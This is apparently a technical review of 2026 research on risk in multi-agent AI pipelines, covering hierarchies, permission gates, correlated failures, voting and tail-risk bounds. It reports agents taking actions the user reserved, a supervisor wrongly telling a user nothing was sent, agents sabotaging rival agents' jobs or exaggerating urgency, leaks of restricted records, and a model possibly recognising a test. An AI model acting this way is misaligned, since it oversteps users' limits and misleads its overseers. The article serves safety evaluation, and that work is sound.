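| Peer network | 8 | 85.7% | 0.6% | 23,000 |
| Hierarchy, one level | 3 | 93.9% | 2.7% | 39,000 |
| Hierarchy, two levels | 7 | 98.1% | 11.7% | 90,000 |
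| Hierarchy, three levels | 15 | 98.6% | 19.8% | 194,000 |

Going from one level to three raised completion by 4.6 points and unauthorised actions from 2.7% to 19.8% of tasks. The third level contributed less than half a point of the completion gain, but it raised unauthorised actions by 8 points and doubled token use.

This looks a lot like the shop's choice between B and A, where A's success rate is five points higher but it has five times as many $20,000 incidents. Suppose that one in forty of the tasks with an unauthorised action led to such an incident. A three-level hierarchy would then have an incident in about 0.5% of runs, the same as A, and a one-level hierarchy in 0.07%, slightly less than B. The one-in-forty figure is invented, because the benchmark counts violations but doesn't measure what each would cost.

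The number of agents does not explain the difference. A network of eight peers took unauthorised actions in 0.6% of tasks, while a three-level hierarchy, also with eight agents doing the hands-on work, did so in 19.8%. Task completion was slightly lower with eight peers (85.7%) than with two (87.0%).

It is less clear why hierarchies completed more tasks. Single agents already finished 96% of the individual steps, so a failed task was often missing only one. A supervisor that compares its workers' reports with the original request can catch a missing step. But a three-level hierarchy also used 17 times as many tokens as a single agent, and Xu and colleagues did not test a single agent that could use as many tokens to check its own work. Supervisors also had instructions to call any tool that might still be useful before finishing, and peers did not. The wording of the prompts may therefore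 explain some of the gain in completion and some of the rise in violations.

The gain was also smallest for the model that did best alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate was 17.8 points higher in a three-level hierarchy than alone, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed 93.5% of tasks alone, gained only 6.5 points. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but a deployer with a strong model should at least check whether a hierarchy is worth using.

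These results have other limits. The office systems were simulated, and each model did each task only once in each structure. The paper's token totals imply that GPT-5.6 Sol ran on only 200 of the 600 tasks, so its figures are less precise than the other models'. Newer models have since overtaken all five.

### How a user's limits get lost

In a hierarchy, agents reword the user's request as they pass it down, and can lose a limit the user set. Xu and colleagues traced one such failure in a two-level hierarchy with GPT-5.6 Sol at the top and GPT-5.4 Nano below. A clinic had to prepare a child's immunisation record for a school, and the user wanted a nurse to review it before anything was sent.

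1. The chief supervisor divided the job between two team supervisors and told both not to release anything to the school.
2. The first team supervisor passed the job to two workers, but its message to them was empty.
3. The workers could still work out the goal from their subtask, but they had no information about the nurse's review. One wrote a plan that ended with sending the record to the school. Both workers then sent it.
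4. The second team had received the limit. It stopped at a draft and asked the user what to do.
5. The chief supervisor told the user that nothing had been sent.

This process probably preserves goals better than limits, because a worker can't start without a goal but has nothing to indicate that a limit is missing.

Xu and colleagues used an AI judge to find the handoff where each limit first weakened or disappeared. This was the first handoff in the chain in 88% of cases, and even in three-level hierarchies the figure was 72%. Deeper hierarchies did not lose limits more often, but when they did, more workers below that point could act on the incomplete instructions.

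This explanation covers only some of the violations, however. With Qwen3.7 Plus in a three-level hierarchy, 33.5% of tasks had an unauthorised action, but the judge detected a lost limit in only 1.3%. So in at least 32% of tasks, an agent took a reserved action even though the judge detected no lost limit. When Xu and colleagues tested the judge, it missed about one in six real losses, too few to explain the difference. Agents in these runs apparently overstepped a limit that had reached them, so repeating the limit in every handoff would not have been enough to prevent the violations.

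The number of tool calls also matters. A three-level hierarchy made an average of 69 tool calls per task, compared with about 6 for a single agent. In both two-level and three-level hierarchies, about 1.1% of tool calls carried out a reserved action, so the third level seems to have increased violations mainly by doubling the number of calls.

### Two remedies with very different costs

Xu and colleagues tested two ways of enforcing the user's limits. Both start with a separate AI agent that reads the request and writes one rule for each tool. The rule states what the tool may be used on and whether the agents may use it now, only after approval, or never. A gate then checks every call before it takes effect and gives it two scores:

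- Scope: 0 if the call fits the rule, 1 if this is uncertain, 2 if it does not fit
- Timing: 0 if the tool is allowed now, 1 if it needs approval, 2 if it is forbidden

The higher score decides. A 0 lets the call through, a 1 sends it to the user for confirmation, and a 2 blocks it.

The remedies differ in which rules the gate uses. The first keeps the original rules outside the team and checks every call against them, however many handoffs came before it. The second passes the rules along with the work, and at each handoff a model can tighten them for the next agent but never relax them. This follows the principle that an agent should have no more access than its part of the job requires.

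The table shows the results for all eight multi-agent structures together, including versions of the four-peer network and the two-level hierarchy in which agents had specialised roles.

| Configuration | Unauthorised actions, no remedy | With original rules | Change in completion, original rules | Change in completion, rules passed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | +0.7 points | −6.5 points |
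| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | −1.9 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | +1.1 | −5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | −4.1 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | −1.2 | −8.0 |
| Sol in charge of Nano | 12.5% | 2.0% | −4.5 | −36.3 |

Passing the rules down reduced unauthorised actions to 0.2% or less everywhere, so it would rank first in a comparison based on violations alone. But it also blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the tasks required, compared with at most 3.5% for the original rules. An agent that delegates work has to guess which tools the others will need, and if it leaves one out, no agent further down can restore the permission.

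The original rules look weaker in the table than they would be in practice. The experiment had no real user, so the system automatically approved every request for confirmation, and most of the remaining violations happened after such an approval. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the results as if the user had refused every request, unauthorised actions fell to 0.1% or less. Completion fell by at most a further 1.1 points, except for GPT-5.6 Sol, where it fell by a further 5.8. The agents had no chance to change their plans after a refusal, so the real drop might be smaller.

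Two safeguards built from the same rules and the same gate can therefore differ by 30 points in how much they reduce task success. A deployer has to measure the reduction for each design rather than assume it will be large or small.

Checking against the original request also requires a gate in front of every agent, which is feasible for a shop that runs its whole pipeline. But *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that controls move out of a single organisation's reach once its agents deal with other organisations' agents. If the shop's agent passes a return to a courier's agent, the shop can check what it sends but not what the courier's agent does next.

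### Harm from permitted steps

In MASDRIFT, a violation is a single forbidden call, but dividing work among agents can cause harm even when every agent stays within its own limits. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built five simulated company workflows in *EAIR* and ran each with ten models, for 1,158 runs in all.

One of the workflows resembles the shop's refund service. Five customer service agents could each grant compensation up to a personal limit, but the total for one customer had to stay under a shared cap. The total went over the cap in 47 of 60 runs (78%). If the cap were $40, for example, two agents could exceed it by granting $25 each, even if $25 was within their personal limits. Agents under more pressure to meet performance targets paid out more and checked the customer's payment history less often.

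In another workflow, an agent passed requests to a specialist with access to restricted records. Restricted information reached somebody with no right to it in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but it never did. The other three workflows failed less visibly:

- A contract went to a reviewer without the necessary policy documents in 62% of runs.
- An email to a customer misstated whether a discount had been submitted or approved in 25%.
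- Reviewers wrongly blamed a supplier for an incident in 20% of runs when a vice-president with power over them had made the claim, but in only 1.7% when an intern had.

These rates should not be read as forecasts. Ma and colleagues designed the workflows to bring out particular failures, and most had no single-agent version for comparison. The compensation test had only six runs per model. Later steps also caught some errors. In the discount workflow, 60 of 96 handoff errors never reached the customer.

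Once Ma and colleagues had located the failures, most were easy to repair. They changed the controls in each workflow and ran it 20 more times with one model. The original failure came back in 3 of the 100 new runs, all in the discount workflow. To repair the restricted-records workflow, they sent the requester's permissions along with the request. This stopped every leak, and the requester still got a response in all 20 runs.

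Like the remedy that did so badly in MASDRIFT, that repair sends permissions along with the work. The results probably differ because Ma and colleagues passed on the requester's permissions, while in MASDRIFT a model wrote a stricter version at each handoff. However, there is little evidence that the repairs work, and new audits of the repaired workflows produced 30 more findings.

When information is split among agents, checking each message separately can miss a leak. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divided a protected record among several agents so that no single message contained all of it. When each message was checked separately, the last agent was able to send the complete record to a forbidden recipient in 413 of 480 trials. Checking all the messages together prevented every such leak. Both checks allowed the same 459 of 480 permitted uses, so checking the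 messages together did not reduce useful work.

Zhang and colleagues score safety and usefulness together. Each test pairs a prohibited use of some information with a use that the task requires, and the system passes only if it blocks the first and completes the second. If D is 1 when the prohibited use happens and A is 1 when the required use happens, the score is

C = (1 − D) × A

A system that blocks everything scores zero on a test that requires both task success and safety. In one experiment, a filter that recognised only the type of sensitive information withheld the prohibited item in about 88% of runs but never met both requirements. A system that identified the specific item, looked up its permission and enforced the decision in software met both in about 99% of runs.

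The paired score is particularly useful for judging changes in structure. When Zhang and colleagues added a relay, an extra agent that only forwarded a message without changing its content, the team made fewer unsafe proposals but also completed less permitted work. They don't report the size of either effect. Counting only unsafe proposals would have made the relay look like a safeguard, although it may just have made the team less capable.

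Dividing up information also made it harder to reassemble. A model assembling the pieces for a permitted use succeeded in 14 of 40 runs, while ordinary software succeeded in all 40 with the same pieces. If a step needs no judgement, replacing an agent with a few lines of code may improve success without adding risk.

The 413 failures in 480 trials show how a check on single messages can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice, because Zhang and colleagues chose the pieces themselves. When agents wrote their own messages around assigned pieces, the last agent assembled and sent the prohibited item in only 3 of 60 cases, all with the small model Gemma3-27B.

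### Which actions an agent sees

Even the list of options in a prompt can change how much harm agents do. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) had two agents prepare separate software releases on a shared system. Each agent's assignment covered only its own release, but the system also let it cancel the other's jobs. Kanchi varied whether an agent's reward depended on doing better than the other, whether the prompt listed interfering as an option, and whether it stated what the agent would gain. Each model ran each of the eight combinations 52 times.

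| Reward | Interference in the prompt | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed with its payoff | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed with its payoff | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the same tools and permissions throughout. When the prompt did not list the interfering action, no agent took it in 624 runs. When the prompt listed the action and its payoff and the agents were competing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it every time. Leaving such options out of the prompt has no downside, but it isn't a complete safeguard. In a second simulation, in which the agents handled security incidents, GLM-5 interfered in one of ten runs even though the prompt did not list the option.

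Kanchi also used the second simulation to test a software block on interference between agents, and here the safeguard increased success. Without the block, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents finished their work in 16 of 40 runs, and both DeepSeek agents in 21 of 40. With it, both agents finished in all 40 runs with either model, because interference had been the main reason for failure. The block could not stop an agent from exaggerating the urgency of its own incident to get ahead of the other, because the agent's assignment allowed it to set that urgency.

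Kanchi deliberately let agents gain by interfering with each other and tested only two agents at a time. Interference would probably be much less common in a refund service whose agents share a goal. A shop that rewards each agent for closing the most cases would be closer to the experiment's conditions.

### Whether structure matters more than the model

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that the safety of a group of agents depends on who communicates with whom and in what order. They argue that better models do not solve the safety problems that arise from this structure and can make them worse.

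Bajaj and colleagues compared two structures using 5,760 fictional loan applications. In both, four agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In the first structure, the agents gave their opinions in sequence, in each of the 24 possible orders, and the last agent decided. In the second, the four gave independent opinions and a fifth agent decided. The models, all now old, were two versions of Llama, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, plus Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 72B.

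With the small Llama model, the approval rate ranged from 67% to over 95% depending on the order in which the agents spoke. With the large one, it still varied by 14 points. The paper also gives wider ranges of 59 and 21 points without explaining the discrepancy. Approval tended to be lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. Larger models also agreed with earlier speakers almost every time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors, compared with about 20% for small models.

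This is good evidence that a deployer should test different orders, but one of the paper's results suggests that the model matters too. With independent opinions, the small Llama model approved about 98% of applicants, including 95% of those with poor credit. In the same structure, the large one still distinguished between applicants, approving 90% of those with good credit and 75% of those with poor credit.

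The other experiments also contradict the strong claim. In MASDRIFT, Qwen3.7 Plus took unauthorised actions in 0.2% of tasks when working alone and 33.5% in a three-level hierarchy, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1.0% of tasks in both setups. Ma and colleagues found that contracts went to the wrong reviewer in 17% of runs with GPT-5.6 Terra and 92% with Mistral Large 3, although no model was the safest in all five workflows.

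Kanchi compared older and newer models in the security simulation when interference was listed and its effect stated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered in nine of ten runs, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each interfered in none of ten. Ten runs without interference are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, and Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was in a test. The newer models mostly explained their refusals by saying that interference would be harmful or unfair, and seldom mentioned that the other agent's work was outside their assignment. They might therefore be less careful about a violation that seems harmless.

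There is good evidence for a weaker version of the claim, that testing models separately doesn't show how safe they will be as a team. The best evidence is the mixed team in MASDRIFT. Averaged over the four kinds of hierarchy, teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions in 1.0% of tasks, and teams of GPT-5.4 Nano in 9.4%. When Sol supervised Nano workers, the rate was 24.9%, higher than for either single-model team, while task completion was only half a percentage point higher than for the all-Nano team.

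The judge's results suggest a reason. Sol lost the user's limits in 45% of its multi-agent runs, far more often than Nano, but when Sol also did the work, it still rarely took the reserved actions. Nano workers were more likely to take them. Putting an expensive model in charge of cheap ones is an obvious way to save money, so many companies will probably build such teams. They should test the exact combination they intend to use, because in this case the risk was not apparent from either model's own record.

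## How risks combine when agents are joined

The risk of a whole pipeline depends on how often each agent does harm, but also on how the agents' losses combine into one loss for the run and whether the agents tend to go wrong in the same runs.

### The largest loss or the total

Shabadi and Alur count only the largest loss in a run, which suits a limit that no agent may break. A drone flight is dangerous if the drone passes within ten centimetres of a wall in one room, however much space it has in the next.

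Costs are different because they add up across agents. Suppose pipelines X and Y each lose money in 5% of runs. In a bad run of X, three agents each grant the customer an undeserved $100 credit, for a total loss of $300. In a bad run of Y, one agent grants an undeserved $200 credit. X therefore loses more on average, even though both pipelines lose money equally often.

| Pipeline | CVaR of the largest loss (α = 0.05) | CVaR of the total loss (α = 0.05) |
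|---|---|---|
| X | $100 | $300 |
| Y | $200 | $200 |

Y loses less than X in total, but its largest loss is bigger. The total is the right measure if the shop cares about how much money it loses. If the rule is that no agent may pay out more than $150 without a manager's approval, the largest loss is the right measure, and only Y breaks the rule.

A deployer who looks only at the largest loss can also miss a breach of a shared limit. In the compensation workflow described earlier, the agents together exceeded a customer's cap even when each payment was within the agent's own limit. A deployer can use both measures in one service by adding up the payments and setting a separate limit for leaks.

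When at most one agent causes a loss in any run, the largest loss equals the total loss. The choice between these two measures therefore matters most when agents fail in the same run. The shop doesn't have to make this choice for compositions A to D, because their figures already describe whole runs.

### The union bound

Suppose agent i exceeds a limit with probability pᵢ. The union bound puts a ceiling on the chance that at least one of m agents does so:

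P(at least one exceeds the limit) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ

If eight agents each exceed the limit with probability 0.0125 per run, they would commit about 1,000 violations in 10,000 runs. Each affected run contains at least one violation, so at most about 1,000 runs, or 10%, are affected, and fewer if some runs contain several violations. This bound holds however the agents influence each other.

If the agents are independent, the exact figure is

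1 − (1 − 0.0125)⁸ = 0.0957

The bound of 0.1 is only slightly higher than the probability under independence, because two violations rarely fall in the same run. If all eight agents always broke the limit in the same runs, the true probability would be 0.0125. The bound can therefore be up to eight times too high here, but never too low. It stops being useful when failures are common. For eight agents that each fail 20% of the time, the bound is 1.6, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The probability under independence is 0.83.

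The union bound applies directly to the largest loss, since the largest loss exceeds $150 only when at least one agent's loss does. Shabadi and Alur use the bound to divide a risk budget among agents, and in their simulation the estimates stayed reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5. The bound doesn't apply in the same way to the total loss, because three losses of $100 together exceed a $250 limit that none of them exceeds alone. But CVaR is subadditive, so the CVaR of the total is never more than the sum of the agents' separate CVaRs, however their losses depend on each other. In pipeline X, where the three agents always fail together, the CVaR of the total and the sum are both $300.

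### Why dependence helps a chain and harms a backup

Many reliability calculations multiply the agents' success rates, which is correct only if their failures are independent. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, work out the error for two agents that succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + c

P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + c

Here c is the covariance, which is positive when the agents succeed or fail together more often than they would by chance. It appears in both lines, but its effect on safety depends on the pipeline.

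In a chain where every agent must behave safely, a positive c makes the pipeline safer than the product implies, because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs. MASDRIFT's three-level hierarchies show roughly this pattern. With 69 tool calls per task and a 1.1% chance of a violation on each call, about 53% of tasks would contain a violation if the calls were independent, but only 19.8% did.

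When a second agent backs up the first, harm gets through only if both fail. If c is positive, the probability of this is higher than the product of their individual failure probabilities. Underestimating the risk of a backup is worse than overestimating the risk of a chain, because it may lead a deployer to release a pipeline that does serious damage, whereas the other error may only lead them to spend money on unnecessary safeguards.

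Suppose the shop adds a checking agent to composition A, and the checker misses 10% of the incidents that staff stage to test it. If its misses are unrelated to the causes of the first agent's mistakes, the rate of $20,000 incidents drops from 0.005 to 0.0005. A's CVaR then falls from $2,100 to $300, which is lower than B's or D's. (This assumes that a blocked incident costs nothing and that the $200 losses stay the same.) But if the checker runs on the same model as the first agent and overlooks nine in ten of that model's own mistakes, the incident rate drops only to 0.0045, and the CVaR to $1,900. A would then still be the riskiest of the four pipelines, although the shop would believe, based on its staged tests, that it was the second safest.

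If the shop doesn't know whether the two agents tend to fail on the same tasks, it can only say that the chance of both failing is at most the smaller of their two failure rates. To get a more precise estimate, it should test the checker on mistakes the first agent actually made.

### Two copies of one model

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how far real agents are from independence. Their main experiment consisted of 18,000 missions, small retail and financial tasks such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist. In each mission, one agent handed its work to another, and code checked whether each agent had followed its contract, a list of rules for the task. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B. The second ran on the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor, or a model from a different vendor, with 6,000 missions for each pairing.

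| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, as a share of missions with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.5% |

With two copies of one model, both agents failed in 36.3% of missions. This rate could not have exceeded 37.2%, the second agent's own failure rate, so the second copy was nearly useless as a backup. Treating the agents' failures as independent would overestimate the reliability of a backup but underestimate that of a chain, in which both agents must succeed. Both succeeded in 59.7% of missions, far more than the 38.1% that multiplying their success rates would give.

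Ministral 8B is a weaker model that often fails alone, which lowers its share of joint failures and makes changing the vendor look worse in the last column than staying with the same one. The odds ratio avoids this problem. It is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded, so independent agents would have a ratio of 1. The ratio was 784 for the same model, about 131 for a different model from the same vendor and about 107 for a different vendor. Changing the model greatly weakened the dependence between the agents' failures, but changing the vendor as well had no clear further effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the odds ratio after seeing the results, but the same-model pair was the most dependent on all five of their measures.

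In a handoff, the second agent may fail because it received bad work. Such inherited errors may have added to the 90.0%, but they can't be the main explanation. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked this with smaller experiments in which the agents never saw each other's output, and pairs with the same model still failed together in 82% to 85% of the missions where either failed.

These were small models that failed more than a third of the time, and some of the overlap probably comes from tasks that were too hard for all of them. Better agents don't necessarily remove the overlap. In another 1,901 missions, Grok 4.5 went first and handed off to Mistral Small. Grok failed only 33 times, and Mistral failed on all of those missions. If their failures were independent, we would expect about two joint failures. Mistral may have inherited some of Grok's errors, but the result suggests that the independence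 calculation can be further off when failures are rare.

The result on vendors is weak evidence, because it comes from one model of each kind, and the models differed in ability as well as origin. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared far more models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, though all are now old. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Sharing a vendor raised agreement by about 7 percentage points on that leaderboard, but by only 2 points on a second one with 71 models. When more accurate models were wrong, they also gave the same wrong answer more often, even across vendors. Buying from a second vendor probably helps a little, but a buyer would need to measure how often the two models fail together before relying on it.

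### Certifying a pipeline without assuming independence

A deployer who makes no assumption about dependence can still guarantee something about a chain. The chance that all m agents succeed is at least

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)

This formula is another form of the union bound. If eight agents each succeed in 98.75% of runs, all eight succeed in at least 90% of runs. But for four agents that each succeed in 75% of runs, the formula's lower bound is zero.

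Bhardwaj and colleagues get a better guarantee by also measuring how often groups of agents succeed together. Suppose each of three agents succeeds in 60% of runs, and each pair succeeds together in 46.5%. The runs where the first and second agents both succeed, and those where the first and third both succeed, all fall within the 60% where the first succeeds. These two sets of runs must therefore overlap in at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of all runs, and all three agents succeed in that overlap. With only the individual success rates, the guaranteed minimum would be 0%.

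Linear programming extends this calculation to more agents. With m agents there are 2ᵐ possible patterns of success and failure. The program finds the probabilities for these patterns that agree with the measurements and make all the agents succeed together least often. To allow for sampling error, it uses a confidence interval for each measurement and divides the permitted 5% error among the intervals. All the intervals then contain the true values at least 95% of the time, so the result is a valid lower limit at least that often.

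Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this method on four copies of one model over 717 missions, in which all four succeeded 53.3% of the time. Measurements of single agents and pairs guaranteed that all four would succeed at least 24.6% of the time, and adding groups of three raised this lower limit to 41.2%. Counting how often all four succeeded would have supported a lower limit of about 50%. The method is therefore only worth using when a team has tested parts of a pipeline together but never the whole. It also becomes impractical for long chains, because fifty agents have about a quadrillion possible patterns of success and failure.

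Using a standard statistical model of dependence to fill the gap can overstate how often all the agents succeed. In the three-agent example, a common choice predicts that all three succeed in 39.2% of runs, although the true figure could be as low as 33%. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated this worst case. The fitted model's supposed 95% lower limit was correct 36% of the time with 250 missions and only 1% of the time with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the wrong number.

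A team can also test whether a pipeline that already runs from start to finish succeeds more than 80% of the time, checking the result after every mission. The team could start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.125 after each success and halve it after each failure. The pipeline passes if the score ever reaches 20, which takes 26 successes in a row or a longer run that includes failures. When the true rate is exactly 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This limit holds whenever the team chooses to stop and however the agents within the pipeline depend on each other. It also holds when missions are related, provided that earlier results never raise the chance of success on the next mission above 80%.

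Both methods certify only how often the agents follow their rules, so the shop would still need its loss figures to work out a CVaR.

### What a majority vote can achieve

Voting is a common way to use several agents as backups for one another. If fifteen independent agents each give a wrong answer 10% of the time, the majority will in theory be wrong only about once in 30,000 runs.

Shared failures limit how much voting can reduce error. In a simple model from *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026), where each agent has a failure rate ε and failures have a correlation ρ, the error of a vote can never fall below ρε. One way to picture this is that the agents all succeed or fail together in a share ρ of runs and are independent in the rest. With a failure rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.3, the vote fails in at least 3% of runs, however many agents take part.

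Voting among models often improves accuracy much less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of questions, but models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested voting among programs that twelve models had written for 224 problems. On average, a single program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, and a vote of five did so 91% of the time. That gain was 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five programs, the figure was 24%. In an older experiment,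 Knight and Leveson found that programs written by separate human teams also tend to fail on the same inputs.

Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which is the most worrying result for tail risk. If rare harm also comes mostly from unusual requests, a vote will protect the shop least against that harm.

Using different models doesn't help if they all get the same bad information from a shared database or tool (*The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, 2026). Three models that read the same wrong order record will probably all approve the same wrong refund.

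The voting step can fail too. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, include this in a model of three agents and a majority vote:

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) × Φ

Here v is the chance that the voting step fails, and Φ is the chance that at least two agents fail. If each agent fails independently 10% of the time, Φ is 2.8%. With a voting step that fails 5% of the time, the system fails 7.7% of the time, and it would still fail 5% of the time if the agents never failed.

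Tunctürk and colleagues applied the model to agents that read official web pages about chemicals and list the hazard warnings. Three models each processed nine substances ten times. The ranges below come from different starting assumptions and don't fully reflect the uncertainty of testing only nine substances.

| Configuration | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05–3.6% |
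| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote, v = 0.1% | 3.6–6.2% |
| Majority vote, v = 5% | 8.3–10.8% |

The vote was much better than the two weaker models but no better than GPT-5-mini, because the weaker models can outvote the best one when both are wrong. With v at 5%, the vote had little advantage even over Gemini. A deployer should therefore compare a vote with the best available agent, which it would otherwise use.

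In the test, the vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single agents. In the remaining case, a server error had removed Gemini's answer. The voting rule then required the other two agents to agree, but Qwen had left out a warning that GPT-5-mini included. The formula had not allowed for a missing agent.

The model treats shared failures as a fraction of the best agent's failures. GPT-5-mini, the best agent, almost never failed, so even the highest setting raised the upper estimate only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The model leaves out the serious possibility that the two weaker agents share a weakness that makes them fail together and outvote the best one. No such joint failure occurred in the test, but the test included so few substances that this could easily be luck.

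### Harm that no agent can do alone

The union bound covers harm that an individual agent does. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes harm that arises only from a combination of agents. Suppose one agent in a refund service can read customer records but can't send anything outside the company. Another can email anyone but can't read the records. Neither can leak a customer's address alone, but together they can. Each agent's own chance of causing a leak is zero, so adding these chances wrongly gives zero for the pipeline. To get a valid bound, the company has to add the leak as a separate event with its own probability.

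Spera proves the general result with a system of three capabilities: u₁, u₂ and a forbidden one, f. There is a single rule, that anyone with both u₁ and u₂ can obtain f. To find everything a set of capabilities makes possible, one applies every rule whose conditions are met and repeats until nothing new appears. This set is called the closure, written cl:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

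An agent with only u₁ is safe, and so is an agent with only u₂, but the two together are unsafe. A deployer therefore can't establish that a team is safe by checking each member separately. Checking every pair isn't enough either, since a rule could require three capabilities held by three different agents.

The failure depends on a rule with at least two conditions. If every rule needed only one capability, the team could reach only what at least one member could reach alone. As Spera acknowledges, the underlying mathematics is not new, and security researchers have long studied how attackers combine harmless-looking permissions.

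The remedy is to check the combined permissions of the whole team. A computer can find the closure quickly even for a large system, but somebody first has to write down all the rules, and a missing rule could make a dangerous team look safe. If the check finds a route to a forbidden capability, the shop can block it by removing a permission the route needs or by putting a gate in front of outgoing email.

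The theorem proves that safe agents can form an unsafe team, but it does not show how often they do, because it deals only with what agents are able to do and contains no probabilities. Two agents that together could leak an address might do so in every run or never. Spera also examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier results. This figure is not a rate of safety incidents, and most such steps are presumably harmless, such as issuing an itinerary that needs both a flight and a hotel.

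## An algorithm for finding the composition with the smallest tail loss

Testing each pipeline as a whole avoids having to combine separate risks, but there may be far too many pipelines to test. Ten steps with three possible agents each give 59,049 compositions, and testing each one 10,000 times would take about 590 million runs. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, ICLR 2026) presents BucketedVaR, an algorithm that searches such a set without testing every composition. In the first version of the paper, *Composing Agents to Minimize Worst-case Risk* (2025), the algorithm minimised only VaR. The ICLR version also covers CVaR.

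### The agent graph and the objective

Each edge of an agent graph represents an agent and has a loss function for that agent's trace. Each vertex is a point where one agent hands over to the next. Because the graph has no loops, a reviewer that sends work back for correction would have to appear as a series of extra steps.

If the agents on path p have losses L₁ to L_m, the objective is to find the path with the smallest tail risk of the largest loss:

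minimise over all paths p: VaR_α(max(L₁, …, L_m))

Shabadi and Alur describe this in their conference slides, *Risk-Aware Agent Compositions*, as the smallest limit that every agent on the path stays within with probability at least 1 − α. The algorithm only has to run the agents on sample inputs and record their losses, so it needs no information about how they work.

Ordinary route-finding doesn't solve this problem because VaR doesn't add up the way distances do. A navigation program can store one best route to each junction because the total distance is the sum of the distances on either side. But if two agents each lose more than $100 in 5% of runs, at least one of them may do so in up to 10% of runs, and the pair's VaR at the 5% level can be much higher than either agent's own.

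BucketedVaR therefore treats α as a risk budget and divides it among the agents. If agent i exceeds a limit in at most a share αᵢ of runs, the union bound ensures that the largest loss exceeds the limit in at most the sum of those shares. This gives an upper bound on the path's VaR:

VaR_α(max(L₁, …, L_m)) ≤ the largest of VaR_αᵢ(Lᵢ), where α₁ + … + α_m = α

The larger an agent's share of the budget, the more of its worst runs the algorithm can ignore. The algorithm has to find both a good path and a good way to divide the budget among the agents on it.

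### A search over two paths

Suppose a shop's refund service has two steps. One agent decides the refund, and another pays it and writes to the customer. The shop has two designs for the service, and agents from one can't work with agents from the other. The upper path runs through vertex M and the lower path through vertex N. All the numbers are fictional.

| Agent | Edge | Loss in one run |
|---|---|---|
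| 1 | Start → M | $900 in 2% of runs, otherwise $0 |
| 2 | M → finish | $100 in 4% of runs, otherwise $0 |
| 3 | Start → N | $200 in 4% of runs, otherwise $0 |
| 4 | N → finish | $150 in 3% of runs, otherwise $0 |

The shop chooses α = 5% and d = 5, where d sets how finely the algorithm divides the budget. The possible budgets, or buckets, are then 0%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. The search runs as follows:

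1. It draws n sample requests, say 10,000, at the start.
2. It runs agents 1 and 3 on these requests and records each agent's losses and outputs.
3. For every budget, it stores the best partial path to M and to N, the VaR of that partial path and the outputs. Only one partial path reaches each of these vertices, so there is nothing to choose yet.
4. It runs agent 2 on the outputs stored at M, and agent 4 on those stored at N.
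5. For every total budget at the finish, it tries each way of dividing that budget between the steps. It takes the larger of the two VaRs for each division and keeps the path with the smallest result.

If the samples match the true probabilities, the agents have these VaRs:

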